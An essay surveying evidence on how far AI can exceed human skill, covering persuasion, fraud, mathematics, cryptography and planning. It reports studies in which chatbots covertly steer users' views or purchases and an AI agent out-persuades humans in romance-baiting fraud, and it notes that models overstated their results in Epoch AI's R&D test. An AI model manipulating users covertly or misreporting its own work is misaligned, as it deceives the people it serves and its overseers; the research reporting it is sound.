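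In the comparison with professional canvassers, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on responses to a new request about four and a half months later. Claude clearly outperformed trained people at getting a real payment, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted evidence from a £20 version of this test.

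A salesperson has more influence over people who are shopping, because they are asking for advice. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and 61.2% with a chatbot that actively promoted them. Adding a clear "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

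This is a large effect on a real choice, but the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so choosing one did readers little harm. When the researchers revealed what they had done, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 payment still kept it. The experiment also had no human salesperson for comparison.

### Debt collection and fraud

Repaying a debt is more costly, and in the best field evidence, AI was worse than people at getting borrowers to do it. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. Human callers then took over, and the gap narrowed to 0.8 points after a month, but it hardly shrank further over the rest of the year.

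Borrowers were less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. The AI callers dated from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so a current model would probably hold a much better conversation. But if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, better conversation may not be enough to match human callers.

The study that most closely matches the prediction's wording is about romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build a victim's trust and then steer them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with either a human operator or an AI agent. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. However, complying with a request in a study is a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings.

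If this result holds for real fraud, the prediction is probably wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor might make allowance for the human operators' limited patience, but that would leave out the main part of the task, since this kind of fraud consists largely of being patient.

### Getting anyone to listen

Outside experiments, most people never start a conversation with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues paid for online advertisements that offered people $1 to talk to one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, even if the chatbot worked as well as it did in the experiments.

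Chen and colleagues estimated that an extra vote would cost $48–74 with chatbots and $100 with video advertisements. The comparison favours chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot keeps its full effect in real life, while an advertisement keeps only 1%, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts suggested. The median expert suggested 14%. If both kept 14%, an extra vote would cost about $7 with advertisements and at least $340 with chatbots. The experts gave no figure for chatbots, so the $340 figure is only an illustration, but the ranking depends on the assumption.

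People who do receive a campaign's message rarely change their vote because of it. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections, even though the people running the campaigns wanted very much to win.

An AI that people use every day already has their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This had little effect on their views over eight weeks, which may be because the subject came up too rarely rather than because people resisted the arguments.

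These results best fit the idea of a resistant audience when people already have a political opinion and are thinking about something else. The book buyers had no settled preference and had asked for help, and most of them took the chatbot's suggestion. So a limit on changing votes may not apply to advice that people seek out.

Average effects can also mislead about fraud. A campaign has to persuade many voters, but a criminal can ignore everyone who refuses. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a particular scam. An operator who tries 50 new people a week would find a victim about once every four years, while an AI that tries 100,000 a week would find ten a week without being any more persuasive.

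## Mathematics, algorithms and computer security

In mathematics and computing, researchers can sometimes prove what the best possible result is, as they did for checkers and Othello. Experiments on persuasion can only compare speakers with one another, because nobody can calculate what a perfect speaker would achieve. In 2026, AI far exceeded human records in mathematics and computing, and for one much-studied problem it also determined the best possible result.

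### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw graphics and run neural networks. The product of two matrices that each have *n* rows and *n* columns has *n*² entries. The ordinary method needs *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*³ in total.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a faster way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. If you cut each matrix into four blocks, the ordinary method needs eight block multiplications. Strassen's method needs only seven, but more additions. The same method can be used to multiply the blocks themselves, and then the smaller blocks within them. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, and the total grows as *n*^(log₂ 7), or about *n*^2.81.

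The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2 because every method has to produce *n*² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, traces how the lowest known exponent fell. The table shows the amount of work each exponent implies, ignoring the constant factors that any real program would have.

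| Exponent | Where it comes from | Work when *n* doubles | Operations for *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary method | 8 times as much | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Best result before OpenAI's | 5.2 times | 3.1 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.8 times | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 4 times | 100 million |

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached an exponent of 2.3755 for matrix multiplication in 1990, and 35 years of refinements to their approach only brought it down to 2.3713. At that pace, getting to 2.25 would have taken another thousand years. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had already reported that the approach was nearing its limit. In October 2026, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* used the approach to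 lower the exponent by less than 0.00002.

OpenAI's AI-generated proof, released the same month, started from polynomial multiplication instead and reached 9/4 directly. It shows that fast methods exist but doesn't construct them. Pass (2026) then constructed some explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. They resemble Strassen's method but use larger grids of blocks. A method that cut each matrix into a 16×16 grid and reached 9/4 exactly would need 512 block multiplications, compared with 2,401 for Strassen's method and 4,096 for the ordinary one. Pass's methods come arbitrarily close to that rate of saving with large enough grids.

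Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that this kind of argument cannot go below 9/4, but left open whether another kind could. On 24 November OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which shows that no other kind can. Maier explains that the proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than the minimum proved in companion papers. OpenAI also wrote a proof of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

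The ceiling turned out to be closer than most experts thought. Researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, which was 84% of the way to the ceiling of 2.25. Someone who believed the ceiling was 2 would have put the figure at 63%. The long halt near 2.37 had little to do with the ceiling. Researchers had reached the limit of one approach, much as Go professionals had stopped improving their openings until they had engines to learn from.

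### Why a better exponent may save no time

An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger without limit, but it leaves out the constant factor, which can be enormous. Suppose a method with exponent 2.25 takes a million times *n*^2.25 steps, while the ordinary method takes *n*³. The first method is faster only when *n* exceeds 100 million. A matrix of that size would fill 80,000 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

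The figure of a million is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a realistic one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Maier expects no change to practical computing. Real programs also spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of memory, and chip makers have designed their hardware around the ordinary method.

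Even the ceiling is known only for how fast the number of operations grows with matrix size. OpenAI's second proof shows that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, but this lower bound can be well below the true minimum. For 2×2 matrices the bound is three, while Winograd proved that the true minimum is seven. For *n* = 10,000 it is 500 million, while Strassen's method needs about 170 billion. The true minimum for that size could be anywhere between the two, so there may be a lot of room for improvement at the sizes people use.

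### Limits that experts believed in without proof

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* integers add up to zero. Trying every set of three takes about *n*³ steps. A faster method is to sort the list and then, for each number, look for two others that cancel it by moving inwards from both ends. Each search takes about *n* steps, so the total is about *n*².

For decades nobody could lower the exponent for 3SUM below 2, and most experts came to believe that nobody ever would. They believed the same about exponent 3 for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both beliefs by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified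 and strengthened.

The gain in speed is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1.6% of the steps, ignoring any increase in the constant factor. To save half of them, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Lowering the exponent for matrix multiplication from 2.371 to 2.25 would cut the steps by two thirds at *n* = 10,000, again assuming, unrealistically, that the constant factor does not increase.

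But the discovery matters to theorists because they had built so much on the old belief. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post, says that each of the two problems has 15 to 20 equivalent problems. Either all the problems in such a group have a faster method or none do. The post also reproduces a draft from two years earlier on why people thought 3SUM had no faster method. The main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find one, which the draft admitted was not mathematical evidence.

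Some people had come very close. Vassilevska Williams had thought of the same approach in 2019, and in 2023 a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, wrote up failed attempts to make it work. Neither tried the construction from a 1982 paper that Anthropic's model combined with this approach. Vassilevska Williams later gave Akmal's notes and the 1982 paper to two other Claude models, and each produced the key steps in about an hour. Without the notes, both failed at the first of those steps in all three attempts. So at least part of the human shortfall came from not following up an existing idea.

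A bigger belief fell later in October. A 3-SAT problem asks whether any way of setting *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis of 1999 held that some fixed fraction of *n* must always remain in that exponent. OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-generated refutations. In the version that Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, *n* shrinks to roughly

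*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

times an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of *n* only at about 10⁷⁷ variables.

Experts thus overestimated the room for improvement in matrix multiplication and saw none in 3SUM, where there was at least a little. A ceiling that people infer from their own failures deserves much less confidence than a proven one.

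### The Riemann hypothesis

Other mathematical achievements have no score. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some trivial cases. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most one part in eight billion.

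Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

Few people expected the proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include this one, by the end of the year.

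A proof is either valid or not, so nobody can improve on a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by proving it more thoroughly. Mathematicians can still move on to other problems, which never run out, and they can improve the proof itself. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A shortest possible proof must exist, but nobody knows its length, and it might not be the easiest to understand.

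The value of the result is also hard to quantify. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books work out its consequences, which are now certain. Any further value depends on new ideas in the proof, and Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet how useful those ideas will be.

Greater intelligence may be unusually useful in mathematics. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, lists it with coding among the subjects where a strong reasoner is "close to godlike", partly because people can verify the answers. Missing facts limit what a weather forecaster can do, but a mathematician needs no measurements of the world, because theorems follow from the axioms alone. Chollet's limit on how much skill a mind can get from its experience is therefore of little use in estimating how many theorems it could prove.

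### Codes near Shannon's limit

In communications engineering, people reached a proven limit without any help from AI. A radio signal picks up noise, so the receiver gets some bits wrong. Engineers add extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved how few extra bits can be enough. If each bit has an independent probability *p* of flipping, the largest share of transmitted bits that can carry the message reliably is

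1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.11 this is almost exactly one half, so a 1,000-bit message needs at least 2,000 transmitted bits. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote uses 3,000 and still gets about 34 of the 1,000 message bits wrong. Shannon's proof showed that much better codes exist but not how to build practical ones.

Engineers took about half a century to build codes that come close to the Shannon limit. In *On the Design of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes within 0.0045 dB of the Shannon Limit* (2001), Chung, Forney and colleagues reported a code that should work with only 0.1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. In simulations, a simpler code needed 0.9% more than the minimum. No intelligence could save more than that 0.9% on the same channel.

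The simulated code handled blocks of ten million bits, which is far too slow for a phone call, and codes for short messages face a stricter limit. But even perfect codes would add little to the total amount of data people can send. Shannon's limit applies to a given channel, and phone companies have greatly increased the total since 2001 by adding channels, using more radio frequencies, more antennas and smaller cells.

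### Factoring and cryptography

Improvement can be worth much more in cryptography, because encryption protects secrets by relying on certain problems staying hard to solve. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on it being hard to find two large prime numbers from their product. People measure the product's length in bits and compete to factor published challenge numbers.

The record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Claude's help (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). That calculation took ten days and about 30 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs) (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). In both cases, AI agents adapted existing software to GPUs but used the same mathematical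 method as before, the number field sieve.

For a number *N*, the work that this method needs grows roughly as

e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a number of 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as one of 829. A 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, so the machines that needed ten days would need about ten months. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis therefore considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of GPUs. A 2,048-bit key, today's standard, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one, and the same machines would need roughly a billion years.

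Those estimates hold only until someone finds a better method, and nobody has proved that none exists. The same is true of most cryptography. People trust it because attempts to break it have failed, but the same kind of evidence turned out to be misleading for 3SUM. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing its unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. Neither company considers them an immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to replace the affected systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

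The replacements are post-quantum standards, which do not share these weaknesses and were designed by cryptographers to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic has also published a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind several of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judges that against the current standards this attack needs vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were already impractical. As with matrix multiplication, the improvement is in how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. But a practical attack, unlike a faster way to multiply matrices, could be worth a great deal to whoever found it first, until everyone else changed their systems.

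### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Most break-ins exploit mistakes in software rather than weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. An attacker has to find a flaw, such as a program that mishandles an unusually long input, and then turn it into a working way to take control. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

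Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting security flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

An unclear gain could mean that existing tools already find most of the flaws that matter, but it could equally mean that the evidence was too thin to tell. The ceiling also falls as owners fix flaws, because a program contains a limited number of them and each fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find. If software had no flaws, the best hacker could do no better than a beginner at breaking in by exploiting them. No organisation runs on flawless software, so skilled attackers still have many flaws to exploit.

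### Reinventing a human training method

AI does less well at some research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results.

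We can conclude from these scores only that the ceiling is at least as high as the human method's result, which is far above what either model reached. The scores are also evidence against assuming that a system good at proofs will be equally good at everything technical. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can use Lean to check immediately whether a step of a proof is valid, while a training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result.

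Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task. But the models already knew of the human method, so their scores don't measure how much better they had become at inventing one.

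## What the cases share and where they differ

When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, it could compare the results only with a human method, because nobody knows the best possible one. Most of the ten cases have the same weakness. Researchers have proved or estimated the ceiling for checkers, Othello, one form of poker, the multiplication of very large matrices and the weather. For most other tasks they can only compare people with machines, so they cannot tell how much better the machines could become.

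| Case | What sets the limit | How we know | Best people | Best machines | What closing the gap is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The scale tops out at a draw | Estimates, no proof | Need about an extra knight against an engine | Unknown, but they rarely beat each other from the normal start | Draws instead of losses |
| Checkers and Othello | The scale tops out at a draw | Proof | Lost under 1% of games in checkers, but all six in an Othello match | At the ceiling | Draws instead of losses |
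| Go | The rules, since one side must lose | Handicap games | At least two stones below, perhaps four or five | Unknown, and weak programs can exploit them | Nearly every even game |
| Poker | Chance and hidden cards | Near-exact solution of one two-player form | Lost 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands at no-limit | Within 0.1 at limit, unknown at no-limit | A steady profit over many hands |
| Sport | Rivals, chance and the body | Season records and recorded decisions | Unknown, but fourth-down errors cost a win every three seasons | – | A few wins, until rivals copy |
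| Markets | Competitors | Arithmetic and fund records | Most funds trail the index | Unknown | Billions for whoever is first, little once others copy |
| Expert judgment | Missing information | Comparison with formulas | Correlation of 0.28 when hiring | Correlation of 0.44 | Better hires, perhaps a quarter fewer missed court dates |
| Forecasting | Chance, missing facts and chaos | Equations for weather, nothing similar for world events | Level with machines on world events, far behind on weather | Unknown on world events, most of the way on weather | Trading profits and better decisions |
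| Persuasion | The listener's resistance and reading speed | Comparison between persuaders | Shift opinions by about 10 points | About 13 points | Little for votes, perhaps a lot for sales and fraud |
| Mathematics and computing | Proven bounds in a few problems | Proof, or only failed attempts | 84% of the way to the best matrix exponent | At the best exponent | No computing time saved yet, but possibly a lot in code-breaking |

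People came close to the proven limit in checkers and error-correcting codes, but not in Othello. In Go openings, matrix multiplication and fourth-down decisions, they stopped improving for a decade or more although better options existed. A long halt in progress is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. A machine can also overtake people and still be below the ceiling. Mind Matters (2021) recounts that AlphaGo Zero, a later program, won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

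### Activities that bring power

Of the ten cases, only trading and hacking are ways of gaining much power, so the argument depends on which cases the important activities resemble. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, quoted in Mind Matters, calls games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, for example, both players can see every piece.

Mathematical research is one of the ten cases, but experimental science is more like Epoch AI's test, because each trial takes time and money and gives a noisy answer. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?, February 2025) considers the idea that people are already close to the limit of how cleverly anyone can manage a research programme, and calls it coherent but unsupported by evidence, since evolution did not select people for such work. That is fair, but nobody has measured how much better a perfect research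 manager would do, either.

Weapons, like error-correcting codes, have performance limits. Physics sets the limit for each kind of weapon, and a different kind can have a far higher one. The best chemical explosives release only about twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, while splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases roughly 20 million times as much. There is little public evidence on how close today's weapons are to the best possible ones.

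The ceiling on hacking depends on how many flaws defenders leave, and there is limited evidence on how many of those flaws skilled people miss.

Military planning combines the hidden information and bluffing of poker with the one-off events of forecasting. Poker professionals who had played hundreds of thousands of hands still lost heavily to Libratus, and a general may fight only one or two wars in a career. Generals could therefore be a long way below the ceiling without knowing it. War games can't settle this, because a planner who does well in one may only have learned its rules.

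Diplomats have to persuade people, but the persuasion experiments involved short chats with strangers who had little to lose. Diplomats bargain for years with governments that have their own advisers and can refuse. They also need the other side to believe their promises. Borrowers in China who promised to repay their debts were less likely to do so if they had made the promise to an AI caller, which suggests that skill at conversation may not be enough.

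Running a firm involves hiring, forecasting and competing with rivals who copy whatever works. A formula can help with hiring, but no experiment has compared an AI with a good chief executive over several years. The best-known argument about how the two would compare relies on indirect evidence.

### Long-range planning in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that extra processing power helps little with long-range plans. They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can tell whether a ten-year company strategy works without trying it.

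Forecast errors grow as people look further ahead, until even a sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, a more intelligent planner has no advantage in prediction. Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or too unpredictable and work on those in between, where effort helps most. They think AI will be most useful for tasks in that middle range, such as engineering.

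Barak and Edelman ask the reader to imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. They accept that AI engineers may be far better than unaided human ones, but both firms have AI engineers. The all-AI firm gains only from having an AI in charge, and they expect that to be worth little. They also doubt that a board would trust an AI whose strategy nobody could explain in terms of revenue or market share.

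Their evidence is a set of scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which economists had matched to men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
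| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

That inference is weak. Suppose the top jobs go to the most successful man in every thousand, and success correlates only 0.25 with test scores. The men in those jobs would score on average about 0.25 × 3.37 ≈ 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the heads of large Swedish companies. The executives' average score is therefore what one would expect if intelligence helped along with many other things, such as experience and ambition. The heads of large companies also score higher than the heads of small ones.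 The scores cover only the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside it would achieve.

Barak and Edelman concede that companies might do better with more intelligent leaders, but find it implausible that firms paying such high salaries would keep choosing the wrong people. The sports cases make such a persistent mistake easier to believe. NFL teams had an enormous incentive to win and still ignored Romer's evidence about fourth downs for more than a decade.

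Two readers raised other objections in the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay. One pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so the essay's argument holds only if no such strategy exists. The other thought the essay had reversed which professions plan further ahead. Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed it, while many company leaders think mainly about the next quarter.

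A planner also doesn't have to predict the whole future. Chess engines usually win without searching to the end of the game, because they search again after every move. A company that predicted the next three months slightly better than its rivals, and revised its plans every three months, could stay ahead for decades. Barak and Edelman could reply that the human chief executive can get the same short-term predictions from AI advisers.

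Whether AI advice is enough for people to keep up with AI depends on how they use it. Correspondence chess players draw nearly all their games with the help of engines. But doctors who could consult Google's diagnostic model did worse than the model alone. A human leader who always deferred to the AI might keep up, but the AI would in effect be making the decisions.

Barak and Edelman's point about training is stronger. If an AI learns only from the final result and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan with 100 steps succeeds 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time, so the AI rarely sees a success to learn from. In a game it can return to an earlier position and try something else, but a company can't repeat a year. This is a reason to expect AI to acquire long-range skill slowly, but it doesn't show that the ceiling on that skill is low.

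### Limits outside the mind

Even a perfect planner may have to wait for a factory or a laboratory. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a task. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use once it has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI in the same way:

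- the speed of the outside world, because cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones;
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them;
- complexity, because even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions of a chaotic system only a little;
- people, whose laws and habits change slowly;
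- the laws of physics.

Most of these limits have a parallel in the ten cases. Missing data limits predictions about defendants and job applicants, chaos limits weather forecasts, and listeners limit what a persuader can achieve. But the cases provide little evidence about the speed of the outside world, because a game ends within hours and a computer can check a proof without waiting for a slow physical process. They may therefore make intelligence look more useful than it is in slower fields.

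Amodei thinks these limits loosen with time, except for the laws of physics. An AI can't analyse data that nobody has collected, but it could help build a better instrument or find a way to replace animal experiments with tests on cells. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He also estimates that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if the number of talented researchers were much larger.

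Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, supports this estimate by arguing that the same few people make many of the discoveries, often with little money and years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of bacteria's defence against viruses, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The faster method for 3SUM similarly relied on a construction published in 1982. But mathematicians could check that method as soon as they had it, while a new drug still needs trials.

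The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu turned the idea of outside limits into a model. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical production, *P*, and intelligence production, *I*. A restaurant, for instance, needs both a cook and a recipe. Total output is

*Y* = (*τ* × *P*^(*ρ*) + (1 − *τ*) × *I*^(*ρ*))^(1/*ρ*)

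Here *τ* is the weight of physical production, and *ρ* measures how easily one kind of production can replace the other. If *ρ* is below zero, both kinds are necessary, and adding more of only one eventually achieves almost nothing.

Their main example uses *τ* = 0.20 and *ρ* = −0.67. If *P* and *I* both equal 1 today, output is also 1. With *P* fixed, increasing intelligence production tenfold raises output to 4.4, a hundredfold to 8.6, and a thousandfold to 10.4. Output cannot rise above about 11, however much intelligence production increases.

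More intelligence can be very valuable even with a limit of this kind, since an economy 11 times its present size would be an enormous change. The limit depends heavily on *ρ*, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu borrowed their value from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American factories. With *ρ* = −0.1, which they also try, the limit rises from 11 to almost ten million. With *ρ* = 0.25, there is no limit.

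One argument for a limit comes from economic history. Computers improved enormously for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. There is also evidence that research productivity is falling by 8–10% a year. This could mean that intelligence is losing its value, or equally that the remaining problems are harder and need more of it.

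The example also keeps physical production fixed, and Kording and Marinescu leave improvements in physical technology to future work. If better designs doubled *P*, the limit would double to about 22. Phone companies similarly added channels instead of relying on better codes. An AI that could only write better recipes would soon reach the limit in this model, but one that could also design better kitchens and robot cooks would keep raising it.

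### Small advantages, speed and copies

Some people argue that slight advantages can be worth a lot, even if a far better mind would be only slightly better at most tasks. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies to the claim that many problems grow so much harder with size that a far better mind could solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern points out that an approximate answer is often enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

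Small improvements can also matter a lot in competition. If a shipping company's profit is 3% of its revenue, saving 1.5% of revenue through better planning raises that profit by half.

Gwern also argues that advantages build up over many decisions, using a 2016 chess engine rated 476 points above Carlsen's peak. The Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 0.94 per game, so it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time if there were no draws. But 476 points is a large advantage, and draws are common in chess. The poker professional is a better example, because a small edge becomes a very likely profit over 100,000 hands.

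An advantage can keep growing only while there is more to win and rivals don't copy it. The Medallion fund and the AI trader on Kalshi both ran short of profitable bets, and bolder fourth-down decisions stop giving a team an edge once every NFL team makes them. Compounding can make small advantages valuable, but it doesn't let them grow without limit.

In another reply, Gwern points to human evolution. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each additional neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet people have transformed the planet. Barak and Edelman give more of the credit to language and shared knowledge. The people who made the scientific revolution had much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors, and Newton's advantage over Archimedes was mainly that he could build on more of other people's work. But an AI can also learn from that work, and people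 can copy a trained model in far less time than it takes to educate a scientist.

Noah Smith's reply in Noahpinion centres on the ability to copy AI, an argument that would hold even if human insight were already near its limit. A company can put its profits into more computers and robots, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI can also handle far more detail than a person. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall, but no one at Zeiss knows the whole method. Smith thinks an AI that recorded everything a factory's workers did could learn such methods and improve them.

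In several of the ten cases, much of AI's advantage comes from its speed and low cost. AI's whole lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited it to human speed and length. AI forecasters only match the best people, but they work far faster.

Copies help less when they all make the same mistakes or need the same missing idea. A team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer contest did much worse than a team of the best ten. Without a student's notes, two Claude models failed every attempt to find the faster 3SUM method, and running more copies might not have helped. Copying is most useful when there are many separate jobs, such as searching for flaws in thousands of programs.

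A reader of Noahpinion objected that capital has diminishing returns too, and that concrete still takes time to set. Kording and Marinescu's model has the same limit: extra copies of an AI increase only *I*. Smith's robots would also increase *P*, but factories have to build them first.

### Choosing which contest to enter

In all these comparisons, someone else chose the task. The ceiling on one task doesn't limit what anyone can gain by switching to another. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses can't get any better at it, but can suggest playing poker for money instead.

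In poker, the choice of opponent can matter more than any improvement in play. Specialists lost 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands to Libratus, while a strong professional typically wins about 5 against weaker opponents. A player who could expect both results would gain almost 20 big blinds per 100 hands by switching from Libratus to weaker opponents, without playing any better. That gain is nearly four times the player's edge over the weaker opponents.

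A good choice of method can also avoid a very hard problem. A spy who wants to read someone's encrypted messages, for instance, doesn't need to factor a 2,048-bit number. Gwern lists other methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as stealing the keys or intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware. Companies also put barcodes on warehouse floors for robots to follow, because the robots used to be much worse than people at finding their way around.

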